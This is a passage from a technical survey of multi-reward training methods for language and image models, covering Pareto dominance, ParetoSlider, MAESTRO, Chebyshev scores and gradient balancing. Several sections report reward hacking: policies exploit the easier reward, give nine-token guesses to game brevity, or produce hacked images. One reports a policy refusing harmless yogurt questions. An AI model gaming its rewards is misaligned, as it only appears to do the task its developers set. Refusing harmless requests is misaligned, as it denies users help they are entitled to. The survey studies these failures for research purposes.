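| Algorithm | Fixed equal weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|
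| GRPO | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| GDPO | 52.5 | 57.2 |
| PPO | 54.3 | 57.8 |

GDPO with fixed weights avoided most of the collapse, which supports normalizing each reward first. AMRP improved accuracy but made formatting worse, and with GRPO only 70.2% of its answers had the right format. The fixed weights scored higher on the average of the three rewards, at 75.4 against 66.8. The problem with equal weights was the objective they set, which the policy optimized successfully.

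These are single training runs, and AMRP's reported settings were the best of those tried on the same benchmarks. The other settings gave between 54.5% and 59.1%, still far above 37.5%. The collapse also depended on the model. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed weights and to 18.6% with AMRP. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for correctness and citations on long-form questions from ELI5, fixed weights raised the citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8.

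Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why the easier reward tends to win. In their model, a policy can pursue an easy quality, which always succeeds, or a hard one, which succeeds with probability $\rho$. Either way, there is a chance $\eta$ of achieving both. Let $f$ combine the two yes-or-no rewards without favoring either. The easy behavior then has an expected advantage over the hard one of

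$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and one success earns more than none. They prove that following GRPO's average update in this model ends at the easy behavior from any starting point.

Their proof covers rules that score each sample by itself, so it doesn't apply directly to dominance, which compares samples. They did test an adaptation of PG-OT for language models. It scored each answer by its squared distance from the nearest non-dominated answer in the group, so non-dominated answers scored highest. The rewards were for a correct answer and for using fewer than 200 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B learned to give nine-token guesses. It solved 15.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 48.1% after training on correctness alone. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct gave 45.3%, with answers a third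 shorter than after correctness-only training.

The adaptation fails because dominance doesn't depend on which reward matters more. If no answer in a group is both correct and short, a long correct answer and a short wrong one are both non-dominated and get the same top score. PRPO would also put these two answers in the same layer, but its weights could then favor the correct one. The adaptation had no stored fronts or reward-model gradients, so this isn't a test of the full PG-OT.

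### Extreme scores and scoring errors

When reward models are imperfect, an unusually high score is more likely than a typical one to contain a large error in the image's favor. Suppose each score is the sum of an image's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, error accounts for half of the top image's lead over the mean. If four such models, with errors independent of each other, judge the same quality and the program ranks images by each image's average score, error accounts for only a fifth of the lead because the errors partly cancel.

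Dominance gives less of this protection. An image with the outright top score on any one reward is non-dominated, so each extra reward is another chance for an error to put a bad image in the non-dominated set. Suppose A's prompt match of 0.9 is a mistake and the correct score is 0.5. The correct score would put A in the third layer, with a normalized PRPO advantage of −1.21. The mistake moves A to the first layer and raises its advantage to +0.52. With GRPO on the equal-weight sum, the same mistake raises A's advantage from −1.37 to −0.23, so the policy still learns to avoid A.

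Reward hacking has the same effect. Ba and colleagues define a hacked image as one that looks worse than any acceptable image for its prompt but exceeds all of them on at least one reward, so no acceptable image can dominate it. Parrot would train on the hacked image unless another hacked image dominated it. In PG-OT's later stage, no acceptable image would serve as a target for the hacked one, which could itself become a target for the images it dominates. The stored fronts are safer in this respect because they come from a model that hasn't yet learned to exploit the rewards, although picking the best of 50 images still favors lucky scores.

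CaPO and GD²PO would both remove A, but neither can distinguish a scoring error from a real trade-off. Neither would detect an error in the scores of an image like B, which is above average on both rewards. Scoring the non-dominated samples again with a separate reward model would show how much of their advantage over the other samples is real.

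## One model for many weightings (ParetoSlider)

Except for Parrot, whose users can pick reward markers, each method so far produces a policy with one fixed trade-off, so changing the balance requires retraining. ParetoSlider, a method for image and video models, trains a policy that takes a weighting (one weight per reward, adding up to 1) as an input alongside the prompt. Users can then favor beauty in one request and prompt match in the next with the same network. ParetoSlider doesn't compare samples by dominance or discard any of them.

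### Rewarded soups

An earlier way to offer this choice came from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They train a separate copy of a model on each reward, then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \theta_k$$

Two rewards require two training runs, after which a user can pick any $\lambda$ without more training. Averaging the parameters can work here because all the copies start from the same pretrained model and their parameters stay close. It fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the copies' scores. Their experiments mostly support this, but they prove it only approximately and for a simplified case.

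Averaging came close to the results of training a separate model for each weighting. The area between the front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training on news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts. In an image experiment with two aesthetics models as rewards, mixing in 10% or 20% of the second copy even raised the score on the first copy's own reward.

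However, training never tests a compromise between the rewards. If one copy makes photographs and the other makes pencil sketches, nothing ensures that their average makes a good mixture. Other methods, such as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026), keep all the copies and combine their predictions at each denoising step. This also needs no further training, but making an image takes more computation as the number of rewards grows.

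### The DiffusionNFT loss

ParetoSlider builds on diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning (DiffusionNFT), a single-reward method from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). DiffusionNFT needs only finished images and their scores, rather than the probability of each denoising step that GRPO needs, so any sampling procedure can produce the images.

It reuses the ordinary training task for flow-matching models. The program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Ordinary training minimizes the squared error of this prediction. In DiffusionNFT the images come from the policy itself, and each has a number $r$ from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). Let $v_\theta$ be the current network's prediction, $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ the prediction of the slightly older network that drew the images, and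 $d = \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}})$ the scaled change between them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\lVert v_{\mathrm{old}} + d - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v_{\mathrm{old}} - d - v \rVert^2$$

For a good image, the first term rewards a change that improves the prediction. For a bad image, the second term asks the *reversed* change to improve the prediction, which pushes the network itself away from that image. Multiplying out the squares gives

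$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert d \rVert^2 + 2\,(2r-1)\; d \cdot (v_{\mathrm{old}} - v) + \text{constant}$$

The factor $2r-1$ therefore works like an advantage, and an image with $r = \tfrac12$ only discourages the model from changing. Zheng and colleagues compute this factor by subtracting the group mean from the reward, dividing by a scale $c$, and clipping the result to $[-1, 1]$.

DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. The starting score was low partly because DiffusionNFT was run without classifier-free guidance, with which the untrained model scores 0.63. Across four single-reward tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time. Without the loss term for bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once.

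### Training on random weightings

Golan and colleagues extend this to several rewards as follows:

1. For each prompt, the program draws a weighting $\omega$ at random. Every weighting is equally likely, except that with some fixed probability the program picks a single reward, or a mixture of just two if there are more.
2. The policy generates a group of images from the prompt and $\omega$.
3. The reward models score the images, and the program normalizes each reward within the group, as GDPO does.
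4. Each normalized reward $A_m$ gives its own DiffusionNFT loss $\mathcal{L}_m$, with $2r_m - 1 = \mathrm{clip}(A_m/c,\,-1,\,1)$.
5. The program adds the losses as $\sum_m \omega_m \mathcal{L}_m$, adds a small penalty on distance from the starting model, and updates the network.

ParetoSlider feeds the weighting into Stable Diffusion 3.5 in two places. One small network turns the weighting into a vector and adds it to the noise-level signal that every layer block receives. Another produces a vector that each block adds to its representation of the image. Both networks start with outputs near zero, so training begins from the original model's behavior. Together they add about 7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model. Golan and colleagues also tried adding the weighting as four extra tokens beside the prompt, which gave weaker control. Applying it only after the last block led to reward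 hacking.

Suppose the six example images appeared in three groups with different weightings. Before the division by $c$, their combined advantages would be:

| Image | 0.9 prompt match, 0.1 beauty | Equal weights | 0.1 prompt match, 0.9 beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.36 | +0.01 | −1.34 |
| B | +0.70 | +0.57 | +0.45 |
| C | −0.53 | +0.27 | +1.06 |
| D | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| E | −1.18 | −1.03 | −0.88 |
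| F | −0.57 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

Image A has almost no effect on training when the rewards are weighted equally. But the policy learns to produce images like A when the weighting favors prompt match, and to avoid them when it favors beauty. GD²PO would drop A because its rewards conflict, whereas ParetoSlider uses such images to learn how its output should change with the weighting.

### Why combine the losses late?

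Golan and colleagues give two reasons for adding losses instead of rewards. The first is the scale problem that GDPO addresses. Adding the raw rewards would give a user who asked for equal weights more of whichever reward varies more.

The second reason is that clipping each reward before averaging can give a different result from averaging first. Suppose an image has normalized rewards of 2 and 0, the weights are equal, and the clipping limit $c$ is 1. Clipping first gives 0.5, but averaging first gives 1. This can't happen in ParetoSlider's experiments, where $c$ is 5, because no normalized reward in a group of $n$ images can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.6 for 8 images and 4.8 for 24. Since nothing is clipped, adding the losses is exactly the same as adding the normalized rewards, which is GDPO without its batch step.

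ParetoSlider compares adding the rewards early with adding the losses late. Early addition made the model jump between photographs and sketches, while late addition gave a real mixture of the two at equal weights. The benefit must come from normalizing each reward first. A third version, which emphasized the largest weighted loss, also failed to produce a stable mixture.

### Front coverage

The main test measured the tradeoff between photorealism and resemblance to a sketch, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Golan and colleagues generated images from 100 prompts and scored them with reward models that were not used in training. They compared ParetoSlider with rewarded soups, with Diffusion Blend, which combines two single-reward models during denoising, and with five separate models trained on fixed weighted sums. They ran the first three methods at 21 evenly spaced weightings.

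For each minimum sketch score, the table gives the highest photorealism score each method reached at any weighting. The sketch scores range only from 0.13 to 0.20, and the published values have two decimals, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Sketch ≥ 0.14 | ≥ 0.16 | ≥ 0.18 | ≥ 0.19 | ≥ 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
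| Diffusion Blend | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.07 | not reached |
| Five fixed-weight models | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

ParetoSlider has the best compromises throughout, which supports training on them directly. But comparing the methods at the same weighting exaggerates its lead. At equal weights, ParetoSlider and Diffusion Blend have the same sketch score, with photorealism of 0.50 for ParetoSlider and 0.25 for Diffusion Blend. With the weight on sketches set to 0.35, Diffusion Blend reaches a photorealism of 0.45 at that same sketch score.

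The poor result for the fixed-weight models is suspicious, because each had as many training epochs as ParetoSlider and only one trade-off to learn. The model trained only on photorealism scored 0.65 on it, but the one with a weight of 0.25 on sketches scored only 0.12 on photorealism. All the intermediate trade-offs seem to lie between these two weights, where Golan and colleagues trained no model. The fixed-weight models were trained on plain weighted sums of the rewards, so the sketch reward probably had more influence because it varied more. Five models trained with separately normalized rewards would be a fairer baseline.

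Golan and colleagues measure coverage by hypervolume, here the area of all score pairs that at least one of a method's trade-offs matches or beats on both scores. A larger hypervolume is better. ParetoSlider scored 0.024, compared with 0.010 for rewarded soups and 0.007 for the fixed-weight models. A method with no reward training, in which a language model rewrote the prompt to ask for a photograph, a sketch or a blend, came second with 0.011. ParetoSlider also scored highest with three other pairs of scoring models. The published errors account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

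The gap disappeared in image editing, where the trade-off for FLUX.1 Kontext was between following an instruction and preserving the original picture. Hypervolume was 0.169 for ParetoSlider and 0.167 for five fixed-weight models, with standard errors above 0.02. Just varying the strength of text guidance gave 0.162. ParetoSlider's advantage here is that it needs one training run instead of five. For video, Golan and colleagues trained LTX-2 on photorealism against animation, but they show only example frames.

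### Choosing weightings adversarially

ParetoSlider draws most weightings uniformly, although some may need more training than others. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) let an adversary choose the weightings. Their method, MAESTRO, trains a language model with PPO and writes the weighting into the prompt, for example as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

The adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over weightings, with one parameter $\alpha_m$ per reward. With two rewards, $\alpha = (1,1)$ makes all weightings equally likely, $(5,5)$ favors the middle and $(0.5,0.5)$ favors the ends. If $J(\pi_\theta, w)$ lists the policy's average rewards when its prompt contains weighting $w$, the goal is

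$$\max_\theta\; \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\, w \cdot J(\pi_\theta, w) \,\big]$$

At each step, the adversary tries eight weightings and shifts $\alpha$ towards those with the lowest weighted scores. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution. For the adversary's step, the program converts each reward into a win rate within the batch, as CaPO does within a group.

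A weighting can score low even when the policy already does as well as possible on it. Suppose the best possible responses to weightings of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) have win rates of (0.7, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7). Their weighted scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, so the adversary moves towards the middle weighting, even though the policy can't improve there. Measuring the gap to the best achievable score would avoid this, but finding that score requires training a separate model.

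The direct comparison with uniform sampling appears only in plots. The adversary modestly outperformed all three fixed distributions for harmless and helpful answers, and its gain was much larger for humorous and helpful answers. The distribution that favored the middle was the best fixed choice for the first pair and the worst for the second, so the adversary at least removes the need to search for the right setting. The adversary also tends towards the middle, but that can't fully explain its gains. Perhaps it helps to start with uniform sampling and narrow the range gradually.

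Comparisons with other methods have numbers, averaged over five runs. For harmless and helpful answers on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful questions, they were:

| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted reward at the worst-served weighting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

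Bone Soups averages models, each trained on a mixture of the rewards. Panacea trains one model on weightings from a fixed distribution and feeds those weightings in through added parameters. Training 11 separate models, one per tested weighting, took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO's lead is large compared with the spread between runs, but these methods differ in much more than how they choose weightings.

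Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on two summarization rewards that barely conflicted, and it gave nearly identical answers at every weighting. Separately trained models also differed only slightly, so there was little trade-off to learn.

### What sharing one model costs

ParetoSlider adds little computation. With two rewards, an epoch took 18.0 minutes on six GPUs, compared with 17.3 for a fixed-weight model. The larger drawback is that each weighting gets fewer samples. Golan and colleagues split the 24 images for each prompt among three weightings, leaving groups of eight. The standard error of a group's mean is then about 35% of the rewards' standard deviation, compared with 20% for a group of 24, so the advantages are noisier.

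The problem grows with the number of rewards. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. The network has to generalize to most of them from similar weightings.

All the trade-offs also share the same parameters. This did little harm in the sketch experiment, where ParetoSlider reached 0.63 for photorealism, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on that reward alone. Lee and colleagues point out that sharing can also weaken the rewards relative to the penalty on distance from the starting model. With two rewards, any behavior that doesn't change with the weighting receives each reward at half strength on average, while the penalty stays at full strength. They got better Pareto fronts with a weaker penalty, though those runs also had a higher limit on the total distance.

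Finally, someone still has to choose the weights, and their values are a poor guide to the result. Raising ParetoSlider's weight on sketches from 0 to 0.3 lowered photorealism only from 0.63 to 0.61, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered photorealism from 0.50 to 0.30. An objective's label can also be misleading. On one of Lee and colleagues' datasets, policies set to be mostly harmless refused to list the health benefits of yogurt because the training reward favored refusals.

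If users can choose any weighting and one of the rewards is for safety, they can set its weight to zero. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, MAESTRO refused with 100% of the weight on harmlessness, but listed deer, ducks and bears with 100% on helpfulness. Rame and colleagues favor personalization only within bounds, so the developer has to decide how far users can move the slider.

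## Which trade-offs each way of combining rewards can reach

A weighted sum of rewards can't select single outputs where the Pareto front curves inward, but this limit mostly doesn't apply to policies that choose their outputs at random. A common argument for Pareto methods is that the limit puts some trade-offs out of reach even when one policy is trained on weighted sums at every weighting, as in ParetoSlider. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) makes this argument about language models, and *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) makes it about robots.

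Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. None dominates another. With a weight of $w$ on the first reward and $1-w$ on the second, their weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the third output never has the highest sum.

But a policy that produces each of the first two outputs half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third output on both rewards. A policy that always produces the third output is therefore not on the Pareto front of policies, and maximizing the weighted sum should not select it.

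A weighted sum can still select some compromises. Among the six example images, B has the highest weighted sum whenever the weight on prompt match is between 0.40 and 0.71, because no mixture of A and C scores as high as B on both rewards.

### Why random policies fill the gap

For a given prompt, a policy's average on reward $k$ is $J_k(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_k(y)$, which is linear in the probabilities. If a new policy follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, then

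$$J(\lambda \pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2) = \lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) J(\pi_2)$$

If two combinations of average rewards are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is achievable too. The set of achievable combinations is therefore convex, so its front can't curve inward. This also holds when averaging over many prompts.

It follows that each point on the front maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards. If a policy on the front has average rewards $J^*$, no achievable reward vector is better than $J^*$ on every reward. The vectors that would be better form a convex set, and the achievable vectors do too, so a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two rewards) separates the two sets. The slope of this line gives weights under which no achievable policy has a higher weighted sum than $J^*$. None of these weights can be negative, because raising a reward with a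 negative weight far enough would move a better vector across the line.

This argument allows some weights to be zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with finitely many situations and actions, the achievable set has flat faces and finitely many corners, and strictly positive weights can reach the whole front.

Proving that the achievable set is convex is harder for tasks where each decision affects later situations, because mixing two policies' choices at every step doesn't simply average their results. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove it for these tasks in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They write that researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade, and that this belief was the main reason for thinking weighted sums too weak. For a language model, the simple argument is enough, because next-token probabilities can produce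 any distribution over complete answers.

### Small changes in weight, large changes in the policy

Even when weighted sums can reach the whole front, it may be hard to get a particular trade-off by choosing the weights. In the three-output example, the best policy always produces (1, 0) if $w$ is above 0.5 and (0, 1) if it is below. At exactly 0.5, all mixtures of the two tie, so training could end at any of them. Lu and colleagues give this as one reason weighted sums miss compromises in practice. Another is that many algorithms settle on one fixed action in each situation, which limits them to the corners of the achievable set.

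Adding a strongly concave term to the reward makes the best policy change smoothly with the weights. One such term is the entropy of the policy's choices, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. On four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method, this approach gave higher returns than earlier weighted-sum algorithms, but making the term too strong lowered the final result.

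Generative models often have such a term already, in the penalty on distance from the starting model. If the starting model produces the three outputs equally often and the penalty's strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution behind DPO gives these averages:

| Weight on first reward | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

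Weighted sums can now reach the compromises between rewards, but most of these compromises lie in a narrow range of weights. *SURF* (2026) keeps weighted sums and adjusts the weights to space the compromises more evenly.

### When weighted sums do fall short

The convexity argument assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to answers. Suppose an answer has two parts, each either formal or playful. One reward pays 1 if both parts are formal, and the other pays 1 if both are playful. A network that can only choose each part independently makes each one formal with probability $p$, so its average rewards are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. At $p = \tfrac12$ it gets (0.25, 0.25), and its front curves inward. Any weighted sum of the rewards is highest at $p=0$ or $p=1$, so training on a weighted sum never selects a compromise. A network that could coordinate the parts would reach (0.5, 0.5) by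 making the whole answer formal half the time and playful the other half.

Language models can coordinate their tokens because they choose each one based on the earlier ones. Limited capacity and shared parameters may still leave similar gaps in the trade-offs they can reach. If only the average rewards matter, a developer can fill such a gap by training two policies and choosing between them at random for each request.

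Qiu and colleagues show that weighted sums can also miss points on the front when policies can't act randomly. In small discrete environments, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that weighted sums had trouble where the front curved inward. A nonlinear score found more of these solutions, but not all, while Pareto Q-learning, which keeps whole sets of non-dominated results, found most of them. Even where weighted sums can't cover some trade-offs, another method won't necessarily produce a better model, as *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) points out.

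Random mixing also doesn't help if every output has to be balanced. The third is the best of the three for someone who wants one output and cares about its lower score. For such cases, *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality from average results to the whole distribution of results.

Most of the dominance methods in the earlier sections wouldn't favor the third output either, so the argument against weighted sums isn't a good argument for them, even where it holds. Suppose a group contains one sample of each output and the rewards have equal weights. PRPO puts all three in the same layer and falls back on the weighted sum, which gives the third an advantage of −1.41. POCA keeps all three but also gives the third a negative advantage. GD²PO drops the two extremes and pushes the third down. CaPO forms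 no pairs, and Parrot gives the third a below-average multiplier under both markers. Only PG-OT's stored front could include the third output as a target.

### Averaging before or after a nonlinear score

The lower of two rewards is a nonlinear score, so the order of averaging matters, as it did for the policy that alternated between images A and C:

| Policy | Average each reward, then take the lower | Take the lower for each output, then average |
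|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) calls the version in the right-hand column "expected scalarized return". It suits people who care about each output. No weighted sum of the original rewards can express this goal, but GRPO can train on it by scoring every sample with the nonlinear formula and using the result as a single reward, as in POCA's harmonic-mean experiment.

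Applying a score $f$ to the averages leads back to weighted sums. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta f(J) = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial J_k}\, \nabla_\theta J_k$$

The gradient of a nonlinear score $f$ of the policy's average rewards is a weighted sum of the rewards' gradients, with weights that change as the policy changes. If the policy averages 0.8 and 0.2 and $f$ is the lower of the two, all the weight goes to the second reward until its average reaches the first's. For an unrestricted policy, the best result lies on a convex front, so some fixed weights would select it too, and the nonlinear score helps to find them.

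*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses the same distinction between probabilities and parameters in its convergence proof. The training problem is generally non-convex in the network's parameters, but some nonlinear goals, including a smooth version of the minimum, are concave over probability distributions, which makes them easier to analyze.

### The worst-reward score

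The best-known nonlinear score is the worst weighted shortfall, which Lin and colleagues minimized for engineering designs. It is called the Chebyshev score, also spelled Tchebycheff, and for average rewards it is

$$T_\lambda(\pi) = \max_k\; \lambda_k\,\big(z_k - J_k(\pi)\big)$$

where $z_k$ is slightly above the highest achievable average on reward $k$.

In the three-output example, with $z$ rounded to (1, 1), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give averages of 0.7 and 0.3, where both weighted shortfalls are 0.21. Other weights give other mixtures, whereas a plain weighted sum switches from one extreme to the other as the weights change. Qiu and colleagues recommend the Chebyshev score for this reason. They also prove that, like Lin and colleagues' designs, it can reach the whole front, even when policies can't be random.

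In practice, training can become unstable because the worst reward alone determines the gradient, which changes abruptly when another reward becomes the worst. Murillo-González and colleagues describe high gradient variance in robotics. A smooth version replaces the maximum with

$$\mu \log \sum_k \exp\!\big(\lambda_k (z_k - J_k)/\mu\big)$$

so that every reward has some influence, with a larger $\mu$ spreading it more evenly. Murillo-González and colleagues adjust the smoothness during training, making the score sharper when the rewards agree and smoother when their gradients conflict. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found the smooth version the most robust on strongly inward-curving fronts, although it had to estimate $z$ as training went on. Noise is a problem for other nonlinear scores too. In one of the attempts described in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026),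 it was more than PPO's clipping could control.

Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that training with the unsmoothed score can come within $\epsilon$ of a point where no small step improves every reward, using a number of samples that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. Such a point may not be on the front, for reasons that also affect gradient balancing, discussed below.

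Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining rewards on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Training with the smooth Chebyshev score gave a final accuracy of 0.44, compared with about 0.36 for a weighted sum. But it also produced answers three to four times as long as those from their own method, COVER, which reached an accuracy of 0.42.

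COVER is a weighted sum with changing weights. It raises a reward's weight when samples that score well on that reward no longer get large enough advantages. In repeated runs with its highest setting, the weight on accuracy grew to 74% of the total. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. This suggests that accuracy had been low partly because the weights were poorly chosen, not because weighted sums couldn't reach a trade-off with higher accuracy.

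### Balancing the gradients

COVER relies on Lu and Jiang's proof that a small update raises any reward whose covariance with the combined score is positive. For the six example images, both rewards have positive covariance with the combined score when the weight on prompt match is between 0.37 and 0.69. Gradient balancing instead uses the gradients to look for weights that improve every reward.

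Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the average reward $J_k$. A small step in direction $d$ raises reward $k$ if $g_k \cdot d$ is positive. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{c}\; \Big\lVert \sum_k c_k g_k \Big\rVert \quad \text{with } c_k \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_k c_k = 1$$

Suppose the gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. They conflict, because $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -0.5$. When the shortest average mixes two gradients, the first weight is

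$$c_1 = \frac{\lVert g_2\rVert^2 - g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 - g_2\rVert^2} = \frac{1.25 + 0.5}{3.25} \approx 0.54$$

The second weight is 0.46, and the average is about (0.31, 0.46). A step in this direction raises both rewards at the same rate, since its dot product with each gradient is 0.31. In general, the shortest average $d$ has a dot product of at least $\lVert d\rVert^2$ with every gradient $g_k$, because otherwise shifting weight to $g_k$ would make the average shorter. According to *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026), the same direction makes the worst-off objective improve as fast as possible, given a penalty on the length of the step.

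Fixed weights can often improve both rewards too. Here, any weight on the first reward between 0.33 and 0.71 does so. MGDA has the advantage of finding suitable weights at every step without anyone choosing them.

If the shortest average of the gradients is zero, no direction improves every reward to first order, and MGDA stops. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives this as the test for a Pareto-stationary point. Such a point can still be a poor compromise. Suppose a policy can produce only two outputs, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it currently produces the first 90% of the time. Shifting probability raises one reward as much as it lowers the other, so the gradients are opposite and their shortest average is zero. MGDA therefore stays at average rewards of (0.9, 0.1), even if the developer wanted an even balance. In a real network, it can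 also stop at a dominated policy, because reaching a better one may require temporarily lowering one reward.

MGDA also gives more weight to rewards with small gradients. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the shortest weighted average is about (0.01, 0.10), so the first reward barely improves although it could rise quickly. Vári-Kakas and colleagues show how this can stop training altogether. In their example, two losses are minimized at the same point, but MGDA stalls where one loss is flat and the other is still high. Training with equal weights reaches the minimum in 1,201 steps. Their method, which divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights, takes 265.

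The same method made little difference on language models. When Gemma-2-2b was trained on preferences for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, its win rate minus its loss rate was only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with equal weights. The four qualities overlap, so they may rarely have conflicted. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics experiment, MGDA did much worse than a weighted sum. Its accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for the weighted sum.

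### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, respond to the stopping problem by letting one reward fall for a while if the others gain enough. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), trains with PPO and computes a separate advantage $A^k$ for each reward. For each reward, it calculates how much the other rewards favor the current token:

$$S^{-k} = \sum_{j\neq k} \frac{w_j}{\lVert w_{-k}\rVert}\, A^j$$

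where $w_{-k}$ is the list of the other rewards' weights. If $A^k$ is negative and $S^{-k}$ isn't, PLC multiplies $A^k$ by $2\sigma(-S^{-k}/\tau)$, which is 1 when $S^{-k}$ is zero and approaches zero as $S^{-k}$ grows. It then adds the weighted advantages as usual.

In the example where MGDA stopped, suppose the second network predicts the average rewards exactly. The common output has advantages of 0.1 and −0.1, and the rare one has −0.9 and 0.9. The equal-weight sum of these advantages is zero for both outputs. With $\tau$ at 0.05, PLC gives the common output about 0.04 and the rare one 0.45, so it moves the policy towards an even mixture.

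PLC also reinforces lopsided samples, which do well on one reward and badly on another. Relative to the group means, image A has advantages of 0.35 on prompt match and −0.40 on beauty. An equal-weight sum gives −0.025, but PLC nearly removes the penalty for beauty and gives 0.17. A is therefore the most strongly reinforced of the six images, ahead of B at 0.13.

Tan and colleagues prove that PLC's update isn't zero at points where a weighted sum's gradients cancel. But a nonzero update needn't lead to a better policy, and their convergence proof assumes that the leniency fades near the end of training. The experiments are therefore the better evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge:

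| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| GAPO (gradient balancing) | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Better of two single-reward models | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

PLC beat GAPO on both qualities, and the results were similar with a smaller model. GAPO wasn't a strong baseline, though, because its average was slightly below that of a model trained on one reward.

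The most relevant comparison removes PLC's leniency, which leaves essentially a weighted sum. This version leveled off at lower rewards, but Tan and colleagues show this only in training curves. Results also varied erratically with $\tau$. The humor and helpfulness rewards added up to 2.72 at a $\tau$ of 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. This could reflect chance differences between training runs, and they report the spread across test prompts but not across runs.

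### Reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives

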